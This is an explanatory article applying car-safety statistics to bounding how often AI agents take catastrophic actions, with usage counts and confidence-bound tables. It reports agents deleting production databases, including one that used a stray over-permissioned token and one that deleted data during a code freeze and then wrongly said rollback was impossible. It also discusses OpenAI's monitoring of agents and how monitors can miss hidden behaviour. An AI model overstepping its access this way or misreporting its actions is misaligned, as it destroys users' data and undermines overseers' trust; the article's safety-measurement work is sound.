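# Statistical bounds on rare catastrophic actions by AI agents

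## Why miles driven could not prove that automated cars are safe

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act, for example by running commands, changing files or sending messages. Each action it takes through a tool is a tool call. A task is one job, from the request to the point where the agent stops, and may contain many tool calls. Most tool calls do no harm. A destructive action deletes, corrupts or disables something of value, and a catastrophic action is a destructive action whose loss exceeds a stated high threshold. How often agents take catastrophic actions matters to anyone who gives them access to valuable systems, but it is hard to measure because such actions are rare.

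Several destructive actions by agents are on the public record. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) summarises three cases in which an agent deleted a production database, the live database that a service runs on.

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, which sells tools for building software with AI, deleted the production database of an application that the founder of the business community SaaStr was building with it. The founder had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change. The agent then wrote that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback function restored the data.

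In February 2026, a coding agent was migrating the infrastructure behind DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. Relying on an outdated record of that infrastructure, the agent ran a command that tears down cloud systems, which deleted the production database on Amazon's cloud and its automated snapshots. The data was recovered a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally.

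In April 2026 an agent at the software company PocketOS encountered a credential mismatch while working in a staging environment, a test copy of the live system. It found an access token in an unrelated file. The token had overly broad permissions, and the agent used it to delete the storage volume that held both the production database and its backups. The hosting provider, Railway, recovered the data from its own backups and changed its interface to delay deletions.

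The agent's instructions did not stop it in any of these cases. A copy that the agent could not reach saved the data each time.

The three incidents show that agents can do this, but we can't calculate a rate from them. A rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, which is the number of units (miles, tasks or tool calls) over which someone counted the failures. People write about the deletions but rarely about the tasks that ended without one.

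Even when the exposure is known, the observed rate can mislead. An agent that has finished ten tasks without deleting anything has an observed failure rate of zero, but that doesn't show that its true rate is zero. Statisticians therefore compute an upper confidence bound, a limit that the true rate probably does not exceed. At 95% confidence, the bound would fall below the true rate in at most 5% of repetitions of the test. After ten tasks without a failure, the bound is about 26%, because an agent that fails on 26% of its tasks would still get through ten in a row about one time in twenty. A longer record without failures lowers the bound.

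### The RAND calculation

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the policy research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles automated cars would have to drive before their record alone showed them to be as safe as human drivers. Their benchmark was the US traffic death rate. In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

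They began with the easiest case, a car that never kills anyone during the test. If the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile is F, and every mile is a separate trial with the same F, then the chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F).

With F at 1.09 per 100 million miles, n is 275 million miles (roughly three divided by the rate). Kalra and Paddock imagined a test fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock, all year, at an average of 25 miles per hour. That fleet would cover about 22 million miles a year and need 12.5 years to reach 275 million. The assumption was generous for the time, since Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015.

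The 275 million miles are a minimum. Driving them would show only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers, and only if nobody died. Real automated cars will have fatal crashes, and the aim then becomes to estimate their rate. The precision of that estimate depends on the number of deaths and not directly on the number of miles. With x deaths, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so getting within 20% takes (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, which the imagined fleet would need 400 years to drive.

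Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers is no easier. If they kill 20% fewer people per mile, a standard test would have an even chance of detecting the difference after about 5 billion miles, or 225 fleet-years. Raising that chance, called the power of the test, to 80% takes more than 11 billion miles, or 518 fleet-years. Detecting a 5% improvement with the same power takes 215 billion miles. These calculations treat the human rate as fixed and known, although it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. Allowing for uncertainty in the human rate would raise the mileages further.

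The same formulas give far smaller numbers for injuries, simply because injuries are about 70 times as common.

| What the miles should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures during the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
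| A rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving could not establish the cars' safety before they went on sale. Developers would need other methods, such as simulation and accelerated testing, and even those might leave their safety uncertain until the cars were in public use.

### What Waymo's mileage has settled

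The formulas from 2016 still hold, but a fleet of 100 cars is now small. Google's project became Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities. Waymo's June statement, *From the road* (2026), reports more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026 and a pace of more than 4 million miles a week. RAND's imagined fleet would take over two months to cover what Waymo covers in a week. Waymo reported a total of 271.3 million miles through the end of June.

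That figure is larger than every mileage in the table's injury column and just below the smallest in the deaths column.

Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets in the same areas. Over 271.3 million miles, that is about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Chance moves a count of 180 by a dozen or two, so it cannot explain a difference of 840. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reported reduction of 95% means about 3 crashes where 58 were expected. Three crashes are too few to estimate the rate to within 20%, but they are enough to show a difference because the gap is so wide.

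The remaining doubt about injuries concerns the comparison more than the sample size. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of human crashes that are not reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be roughly three quarters. The total also pools all versions of the software, although the cars have changed over the years. Waymo defends the pooling because smaller slices of the mileage would have less statistical power, and it leaves the safety of each new release to a separate review. The comparison also covers only surface streets, not freeways, in cities that get little snow.

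An outside check found a difference in the same direction and of roughly the same size. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American road-safety research body, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police. The second figure varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

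Calculating a crash rate took a lot of work on both the crash count and the mileage. Companies had to report even trivial contact as a crash, and IIHS judged that only 22% of 736 crashes on public roads were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report. The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because federal rules require companies to report their crashes but not their miles, and no other company voluntarily reports its driverless mileage.

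### Why deaths are harder to count

At the human rate that RAND used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles of driving would lead to about three deaths. A fleet exactly as deadly as the average human driver would have roughly a 5% chance of driving that far without one. A record with no deaths would therefore only now be getting long enough to suggest that the cars are safer than human drivers. With one death, the cars would need about 435 million miles to bring the upper confidence bound down to the human rate, and with two, about 578 million.

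People have died in crashes that involved Waymo cars, though in the known examples another driver started the crash. In San Francisco in January 2025, according to the tracker Humanoid Liability, a Tesla going about 95 miles per hour hit vehicles waiting at a red light, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and Boing Boing (2025) reported that a second vehicle then struck the rider and fled. A crash in Dallas in August 2026, after the period that the 271.3 million miles cover, appears under the CBS News headline *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that this Waymo was also empty. Waymo publishes no separate rate for fatal crashes, so these are examples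 rather than a complete count.

Waymo's cars do not seem to be at fault in most of their crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Deaths in blameless crashes should still count, because the human benchmark also includes blameless drivers. Removing these crashes from one side only would make the comparison meaningless, and removing them from both would require a ruling on fault in every human crash. Counting the two deaths from 2025 and assuming there were no others gives an observed rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles and an upper bound of 2.3, about twice the human figure. With this record, the cars could be much safer than human drivers or a good deal more dangerous.

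Even this comparison is rough, because the units differ. In Waymo's example, two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. RAND's benchmark is like the first rate, because it divides deaths by everybody's miles, while a tally of fatal crashes involving a Waymo is like the second. The tally should be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes per mile on the same streets, which is higher than the number of fatal crashes per mile whenever such crashes involve more than one vehicle. A better benchmark would make the comparison fairer, but it would not remove the uncertainty that comes from having so few deaths to count. Waymo says it has not driven enough to detect a statistically significant difference in fatalities.

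How long that will last depends on how good the cars are. If they halve the death rate, a test with 80% power needs more than a billion miles, or over five years of driving at 4 million miles a week. If they reduce it by only 20%, the 11 billion miles take 54 years at that pace. Until then, the evidence on deaths is indirect. Serious injuries have fallen steeply. Waymo also reconstructed fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, and its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is decent evidence, but unlike a count of actual deaths, it relies on the simulation being faithful and on deaths falling along with injuries.

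The RAND formula can be applied to tasks as well as miles. If agents completed 275 million tasks without a catastrophic action, the upper bound would be the same, about one catastrophic action per 92 million tasks. Car makers could not build up exposure quickly, because a car has to travel every mile and each extra car costs money to build and run. Agents are software, so thousands of copies can work at once, at any hour. If together they finish tens of millions of tasks a day, they pass 275 million within days or weeks, which might remove the obstacle that car makers faced.

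## How many tasks AI agents run, and how many could do serious damage

No one seems to have counted all the tasks that AI agents run, but companies and researchers have published partial counts. The best count is large enough to show whether agents could run more than 275 million tasks within weeks.

### What the published counts cover

The most useful count comes from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a sample of US Copilot usage records from the first week of June 2026. In that week, 3.2 million people held 13.5 million sessions with Copilot's coding agent. They sent it 95.1 million requests, and it made 774.7 million tool calls in response.

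A session here is a whole conversation, which may include several requests. A task is one request and everything the agent does before it hands back control. In about 20% of requests, the agent called no tool and only wrote an answer. The other 80% come to 76 million tasks a week, or 11 million a day. At that rate, agents reach 275 million tasks in about 25 days.

Eleven million a day is a defensible lower bound on the number of tasks that all agents run, because it leaves out the Copilot records outside the sample, every other country and every other agent. Public records on GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code, suggest that use has risen since June rather than fallen. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) tracks pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that carry a visible mark of an agent. In a week of late November, Anthropic's Claude Code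 accounted for 1.9 million of them, 19% more than four weeks earlier. OpenAI's Codex accounted for 286,000 and the code editor Cursor for 107,000, each down 10%.

Together these make about 330,000 pull requests a day. One pull request is roughly one task, so the public record contains only about 3% as many tasks as the Copilot sample. It leaves out private projects, work that agents do under a developer's own name, and every task that doesn't end in a pull request. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that agents had built a large proportion of the new projects it studied almost entirely, and that it had still missed a significant amount of agent activity.

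The public counts are also unstable. According to Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, large estimates can swing by 30 to 40% between runs. Amplifying's latest figures show that Copilot's cloud agent fell by 99% in four weeks, to 170 pull requests a week, and Google's agent Jules fell to 9. Amplifying treats the Copilot decline as real, but two collapses at once look more like broken detection. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) still found about 840 runs a day on GitHub's cloud agent platform in September, even though it covered only popular public projects. Its dataset holds 635,886 runs from May 2025 to September 2026. The Copilot sample contains that many requests in a little over an hour, so the value of *AgentLogs* is that it records every command.

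User counts are harder to convert into task counts. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in early June, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). If they each sent about 30 requests a week, like the average Copilot user in the sample, Codex would add about 21 million requests a day. In July OpenAI announced 9 million active users for Codex and ChatGPT Work combined. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026), criticised that figure as vague because OpenAI had not explained what a user must do, or over what period, to count as active.

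The largest published number comes from the business software company Salesforce. Its AI agents and features handled 7.2 billion tasks in one quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). That is nearly 80 million a day. Salesforce counts these tasks in its own unit, the Agentic Work Unit, and recalibrated the previous quarter's total to 4 billion, according to Faisal's *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (2026). Because the unit changes between quarters, it is a poor basis for a failure rate. Some of the "features" may also not be agents.

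A worldwide total of 100 million tasks a day seems plausible for late 2026, but this is an assumption that no published count confirms. The total is about nine times the lower bound. At that rate, agents would run 275 million tasks in under three days.

### From tool calls to tasks

A count of agent tasks gives a one-line edit the same weight as a day's work, whereas every mile a car drives is the same length. In a sample of individual Codex users, 80.6% had made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than half an hour, and 25.6% had made one that would take more than eight hours, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). These times are rough because a model estimated them. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's study of the same product, found that the share of users who make eight-hour requests rose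 almost tenfold in the first half of 2026.

Tool calls are a more uniform unit, and four datasets record how many a task takes. They are the Copilot sample, *AgentLogs*, *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which contains the records of 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, and *SWE-chat*, which contains the sessions of open-source developers. The datasets use conflicting terms. Richards and colleagues, for example, call a single request a "session" and the whole conversation a "task". The table uses the same definitions for all four.

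| Where the agents worked | Tool calls per request | Tool calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot in code editors, US sample | mean 7.6, median 4 | mean 43.6, median 13 |
| Claude Code and Codex, 43 developers | mean 10.8, median 2 | mean 101, median 25 |
| Coding agents of open-source developers | mean 5.6 | mean 59 |
| GitHub's cloud agents on popular public projects | mean 45.6 | mean 78 |

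A request to a cloud agent takes about six times as many calls as a request in a code editor, probably because the developer hands over a whole job and leaves. The averages are uncertain even within one dataset. Liu and colleagues report an average of 43.6 calls per conversation for Copilot, but their published totals imply 57.

A rate per tool call can be turned into a rate per task. Suppose each call has a chance p of being catastrophic. The chance that a call is not catastrophic is 1 − p, and if the calls are independent, the chance that all m calls in a task pass without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

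1 − (1 − p)ᵐ,

which is very close to m × p when that product is small. With p at 1 in 10 million and 44 calls, the average Copilot conversation, the result is about 4.4 in a million, or one conversation in 227,000. For a single request with 7.6 calls it is 0.76 in a million. The agent behaves identically in both cases, so anyone who quotes a rate "per task" without defining the task could be off by a factor of six.

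At that rate, the 774.7 million calls in the Copilot sample would contain about 77 catastrophic actions in a week, regardless of how the calls are grouped. That many catastrophes in one product would be hard to hide, which suggests the real rate is lower, at least if the threshold for a catastrophe is high.

The calls in a task are not independent. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions may delete one thing after another, so that several catastrophic calls fall in the same task. The formula then overstates the share of tasks that go wrong. However the calls depend on each other, that share cannot exceed m × p, the average number of calls per task multiplied by the average rate per call.

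The average number of tool calls per conversation matters more than the median, because long conversations account for so many of the calls. In the Copilot sample, 7.8% of conversations grew so long that the software had to summarise them, and these contained 38.9% of all tool calls. If every call were equally dangerous, these conversations would also cause about 39% of the catastrophes. Among the 43 developers, one conversation in a hundred had at least 1,438 calls. If each call has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe, a conversation with 1,438 calls has a chance of about 1 in 7,000, more than 30 times that of an average Copilot conversation.

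Some calls are also more dangerous than others. About 9% of Copilot requests turn into a long series of errors and retries, with a median of 34 rounds of tool calls. The PocketOS deletion also followed an error. If agents improvise more after an error, the calls that follow errors are riskier than the average call.

### How many calls could do harm

Most tool calls could not destroy anything. In the Copilot sample, 35% of calls read a file and 17% ran a terminal command. A single terminal command can delete a database, but Liu and colleagues didn't collect the text of the commands, so they can't distinguish those that run a test from those that delete something.

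Richards and colleagues collected the commands, and 37% of the calls in their data involve a command line. But those agents work in a temporary sandbox that GitHub creates for each run, so wiping its disk does little damage. The DataTalks.Club agent, by contrast, had access to live infrastructure. The number of dangerous calls therefore depends on what an agent can reach as well as which tools it uses.

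The most direct published evidence is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic drew 998,481 tool calls at random from its public API, which other companies use to build on its models. It used its model Claude to label each call based on the preceding instructions and conversation. Claude classified 0.8% of the calls as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It classified 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% as having a person involved in some way.

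The 73% is an upper bound on the share of calls with human involvement. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. People also seem to be involved less often in harder work, in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks compared with 87% on the simplest ones.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, where by default the user must approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still watching. Letting the agent run and interrupting it when needed is probably sensible for ordinary programming, but it protects less well against deletions,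 because the user may interrupt only after the data is gone.

With almost a million calls, the sampling error in the 0.8% is only about 0.02 percentage points, but labeling errors could change the figure much more. If Claude labeled one in 200 reversible calls as irreversible, those mistakes would make up more than half of the 0.8%. Anthropic also could not tell real work from simulations and security tests, and it saw only its own customers' traffic, from late 2025 and early 2026.

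Irreversible actions aren't always destructive. A mistaken email can't be unsent, but it usually does little harm. The deletions at SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS were destructive, but all turned out to be reversible. Someone who knew about the backups when labelling those calls might have put them among the harmless 99.2%. The remaining 0.8% is a rough estimate of the share of calls that could do serious damage, and it could be too high or too low.

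Anthropic could not group the API calls into sessions, so the study does not report what share of tasks contain an irreversible call. If 0.8% of Copilot's calls were irreversible too, the earlier formula implies that at most about 6% of requests would contain one, given an average of 7.6 calls per request. About 30% of conversations of 44 calls would contain one if irreversible calls were spread at random, and fewer if they were clustered, as when an agent sends a hundred emails in a row.

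### Which denominator a safety claim should use

Suppose agents make a billion tool calls without a catastrophe. The upper confidence bound on the catastrophe rate is about three divided by the number of trials, or 3 in a billion per call. If only irreversible calls could have caused a catastrophe, and they made up 0.8% of the total, there were only 8 million relevant trials. The bound is then 3.8 in 10 million per irreversible call, which is 125 times higher. If a person was also involved in 73% of those irreversible calls, only about 2.2 million were unsupervised, and the bound for an unsupervised irreversible call rises to 1.4 in a million.

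These bounds all come from the same record. For another billion calls of the same kind, the first two each allow about three catastrophes. They differ when the mix of work changes. If a company gives the agent a job in which 10% of calls are irreversible, the next billion calls will include 100 million irreversible ones, and the bound per irreversible call allows about 38 catastrophes. The bound per call would still allow about three, because it applies the old jobs' risk per call to the new one.

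Adding harmless calls can lower an agent's catastrophe rate without making the agent safer. Suppose an agent has caused ten catastrophes in a billion calls, or one per 100 million. If its users then add nine billion calls that only read files, the rate falls to one per billion, although the number of catastrophes hasn't changed. If the agent had caused no catastrophes, the same nine billion calls would lower the upper bound on its rate from 3 in a billion to 3 in 10 billion, even though none of them gave it a chance to do harm. This happens whenever harmless uses grow faster than dangerous ones, whether or not anyone intends it. Waymo limits the equivalent problem by comparing its cars with human drivers on similar streets, so easy miles don't count for only one side.

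For some purposes, the right denominator is still all tasks. An insurer that covers a fixed mix of work can use the rate over all tasks to estimate how many catastrophes to expect. Someone deciding whether to give an agent access to a production database needs the rate among tasks with that kind of access, and millions of tasks without it provide very little evidence about that rate.

The type of tool an agent uses is not enough to separate dangerous tasks from harmless ones. The PocketOS agent got its token by reading a file, a step that would be missed by a count that excluded all file reads as harmless. A better denominator for a claim about catastrophic actions is the number of tasks in which the agent could reach and destroy something valuable, including through credentials that nobody meant it to use. The people counting also have to decide which tasks qualify before they know how the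 tasks ended. Otherwise they may include tasks because they ended in disaster and leave out similar ones that ended well, which makes the rate too high.

No one seems to have published a count of agent tasks that could do serious damage, so the share of tool calls that are irreversible is used here as a stand-in. At the pace of the Copilot sample, agents make a billion tool calls in nine days. If 0.8% of those are irreversible, agents would make a billion irreversible calls in a little over three years. If agents instead run 100 million tasks a day, with 7.6 calls each, they would make about 6 million irreversible calls a day at the same rate and reach a billion in five or six months.

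## What a long run without a catastrophe proves

Agents run enough tasks to reach a billion within months. If none of them ended in a catastrophe, we could use the reasoning behind RAND's figure of 275 million miles to calculate which failure rates that record rules out.

RAND chose a rate and solved for the miles. Here the record is known: n clean tasks, meaning that none ended in a catastrophic action. The unknown is p, the chance that a task ends in one. If p is the same for every task and the tasks are independent (tasks that share a model or a company's systems often aren't), the upper confidence bound is the p that solves

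(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the zero-event bound, and statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. For ten tasks, the shortcut gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. For 100 tasks, the figures are 3% and 2.95%, and for millions of tasks the difference is negligible.

A record with a few failures needs a larger number than three. When n is large and p is small, the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number of failures, m = n × p. The chance of no failures is e⁻ᵐ and the chance of exactly one is m × e⁻ᵐ. After one failure, the bound is therefore the m at which one failure or fewer would have a 5% chance:

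e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m) = 0.05.

The solution is m = 4.74, so p is at most about 4.7/n after one catastrophe. This bound is 58% higher than the 3/n for a run with no catastrophes, and the agent needs 58% more tasks in total, with no further catastrophe, to bring it back to its earlier value. For two catastrophes, adding the term e⁻ᵐ × m²/2 raises the bound to 6.3/n.

| Tasks completed | Time at 11 million tasks a day | Bound with no catastrophe | Bound with one | Bound with two |
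|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 hours | 1 in 334,000 | 1 in 211,000 | 1 in 159,000 |
| 10 million | 22 hours | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 2.1 million | 1 in 1.6 million |
| 100 million | 9 days | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 21 million | 1 in 16 million |
| 1 billion | 3 months | 1 in 334 million | 1 in 211 million | 1 in 159 million |
| 10 billion | 2.5 years | 1 in 3.3 billion | 1 in 2.1 billion | 1 in 1.6 billion |

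The figure of 11 million tasks a day comes from the Copilot sample. If agents run 100 million a day, they would complete a billion tasks in ten days. Even if none of those tasks caused a catastrophe, the resulting bound would still allow one about every three days.

### What the 95% refers to

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. After a billion tasks without a failure, the observed rate is zero and the bound is one in 334 million. The true rate probably lies somewhere between them, but the record doesn't show where. An agent that fails once in 5 billion tasks has an 82% chance of completing a billion without a failure, and it would then have the same bound as an agent that never fails.

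The 95% only limits how often an unsafe agent would produce a clean record, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains. It is not the probability that an agent with a clean record is safe, which also depends on how common unsafe agents were to begin with.

Suppose developers test 1,000 agents on a million tasks each. Of these agents, 900 have a true failure rate of 3 in a million and 100 never fail. About 45 of the 900 will have no failures in the test by chance. Together with the 100 that never fail, that makes 145 agents with clean records. About 31% of these have the higher failure rate, but the same 95% bound on the failure rate applies to all 145.

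### A record from OpenAI

OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. By March 2026, it had monitored tens of millions of trajectories over five months, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). A trajectory is the log of one agent session and may contain several tasks. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, and about 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert.

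If "tens of millions" means 20 million trajectories, the fewest the phrase allows, the zero-event bound is one highest-severity event in 6.7 million trajectories. If it means 90 million, the bound is one in 30 million. OpenAI reserves the highest severity level for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. Wiping a database through a misunderstanding might not reach that level, so the bound does not cover all catastrophic actions.

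There are enough moderate alerts to estimate a rate. A thousand in 20 million is one in 20,000, with a sampling error of about 6%. But many came from OpenAI's staff trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rate in ordinary work is lower.

The moderate alerts don't tighten the bound on the rare events unless we know from other evidence how often such behaviour turns into something worse. None of the 1,000 or so alerts was of the highest severity, so by the rule of three at most 0.3% of alerts are. Multiplying 0.3% by the alert rate of one in 20,000 gives 1.5 in 10 million, which is the bound we already had.

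In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) suggested testing automated cars on crashes instead of deaths. That would take only about a million miles, and seat belts and airbags would still keep most crashes from killing anyone. For AI agents, the closest equivalent to a seat belt is a backup that the agent can't access.

All of this assumes that the monitor catches every event. Let s be the share of highest-severity events that it catches. An event then enters the record with probability s × p per trajectory, so the clean record puts a limit on s × p:

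s × p ≤ 3/n, and therefore p ≤ 3/(n × s).

With 20 million trajectories and a monitor that catches half of the events, the bound doubles to one in 3.3 million. If the monitor catches 10%, the bound is one in 670,000, and at 1% it is one in 67,000. Without some evidence about s, the share of events the monitor catches, the record gives no bound.

OpenAI has acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure how many events the monitor misses in real traffic. The best sign is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. If there were 30 such reports, the same zero-event calculation would put the share of missed cases at no more than 9.5%, and the bound on p would rise by only about a tenth. (Each of the two bounds can be wrong 5% of the time, so the combined confidence would be at least 90%, not 95%.)

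But employees report only what they notice, and those cases are probably also the easiest for a monitor to catch. Employees and the monitor could both miss an agent that hides what it is doing. OpenAI's monitor also scored perfectly in tests where an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI says these tests are easier than real use in several respects.

A little under 0.1% of the traffic, or 20,000 trajectories, ran outside the monitoring, mostly in custom or local setups. Leaving these trajectories out hardly changes n, but the record then contains no evidence about these unusual setups, where agents may be most dangerous.

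Events since March could also change the bound. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). If one of the six belonged in this record at the highest severity, the numerator would rise from 3 to 4.7. If all six did, it would rise to 11.8. The trajectories since March would also raise n, so the bound could rise or fall.

Safeguards that act before any harm is done make a record harder to interpret. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a safety monitor in a car that can either allow a planned manoeuvre or intervene. If the car brakes and nothing happens, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to judge whether it needed to brake. The same is true when a person rejects an agent's command. A clean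 record under human review bounds how often the agent and the reviewer fail together, but the agent could fail much more often when it works alone.

### Adding what people believed beforehand

People who ask whether an agent is safe usually want the probability that its failure rate is low, given its record. Bayes' theorem gives this probability, but it needs a prior, a probability distribution for p that describes someone's beliefs before seeing the record.

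A uniform prior treats every catastrophe rate p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean tasks, the probability that p is below x is 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹, which reaches 95% when x is about 3/n. This is the same bound as before, but for anyone who accepts the prior, p now has a 95% probability of being below it. The prior is hard to accept because, before any testing, it assigns a 50% chance that the agent causes a catastrophe in more than half of its tasks, and only a one-in-a-million chance that it does so less than once in a million tasks.

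The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on rates near 0 and near 1. Statisticians like it because it leads to the same conclusions whether they work with the rate itself or, for example, its logarithm. It puts the chance that the rate is below one in a million at about one in 1,600, and after n clean tasks the 95% bound is 1.9/n. For OpenAI's 20 million trajectories, that changes the bound from one in 6.7 million to one in 10.4 million. A record with no failures is not enough to determine which prior is better.

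Zhao and colleagues avoid choosing a full prior by using conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only what they can defend, such as 90% confidence before any road testing that the car meets its engineering goal. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim, so the assessor can't gain confidence from assumptions they didn't mean to make.

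Call the goal ε, the prior confidence in it θ, and the rate that the assessor wants to rule out p₀. With no failures, the worst prior has just two points. It puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal, and the rest on a rate just above p₀. After n clean trials, the confidence that the rate is at most p₀ is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p₀)ⁿ].

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives approximately

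n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p₀ − ε).

For cars, Zhao and colleagues set p₀ to the human death rate and ε a hundred times lower. The cars then need 69 million miles without a death if prior confidence is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%. The formula gives about the same figure as RAND's 275 million when prior confidence is close to 50%. At 95%, the required mileage is zero because the assessor already believes the claim as firmly as the test requires.

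The table applies the same methods to the claim that an agent causes fewer than one catastrophe in 100 million tasks. The goal is again a hundred times stricter than the claim. When there has been one catastrophe, the conservative method also requires the assessor to set a lower limit on the catastrophe rate. The table uses 10⁻¹⁵, the value that Zhao and colleagues chose.

| Method | Tasks needed with no catastrophe | Tasks needed with one |
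|---|---|---|
| Classical bound | 300 million | 474 million |
| Uniform prior | 300 million | 474 million |
| Jeffreys prior | 192 million | 391 million |
| Conservative, 90% prior confidence | 75 million | 1.7 billion |
| Conservative, 10% prior confidence | 519 million | 2.1 billion |

A single catastrophe turns the confident assessor's advantage into a large disadvantage, because the worst prior changes with the data. After a failure, the worst prior gives the "safe" possibility the lowest failure rate allowed. Even one failure would be extremely unlikely at that rate, so the failure is strong evidence for the unsafe possibility. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a longer study from 2020, adds that the worst prior also depends on which question the assessor asks.

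The method lets an assessor count good evidence about the design. Zhao and colleagues have in mind simple safety systems that engineers can verify without relying on machine learning. An agent's equivalent would be permissions that keep it away from production data. Prior confidence of 90% may be reasonable if engineers have checked those permissions, but it probably isn't if it comes from the agent's good behaviour in a demonstration. No number of clean tasks can support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor has offered no reason to believe anything stricter.

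An assessor with a conservative prior can still be misled by poor data or by wrongly assuming that tests are independent. Salako and Muhammad found that failure counts that don't distinguish between types of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), an assessor who doesn't assume independence can even lose confidence as a very long failure-free run continues.

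### How long a clean record should last

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much longer a program that has never failed is likely to keep working. They were responding to requirements that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours, as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011).

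Under a uniform prior on the failure rate, the chance that n clean tasks will be followed by another m is

n / (n + m).

For m = n, the chance of no failure is 50%. This follows from the same beliefs as a 95% bound, although it looks more pessimistic. After n clean tasks, the average rate under this prior is about 1/n, so we should expect about one failure in the next n tasks. If the rate were known to be exactly 1/n, the chance of no failure would be 37%. The chance is 50% instead because the rate might be much lower than its average.

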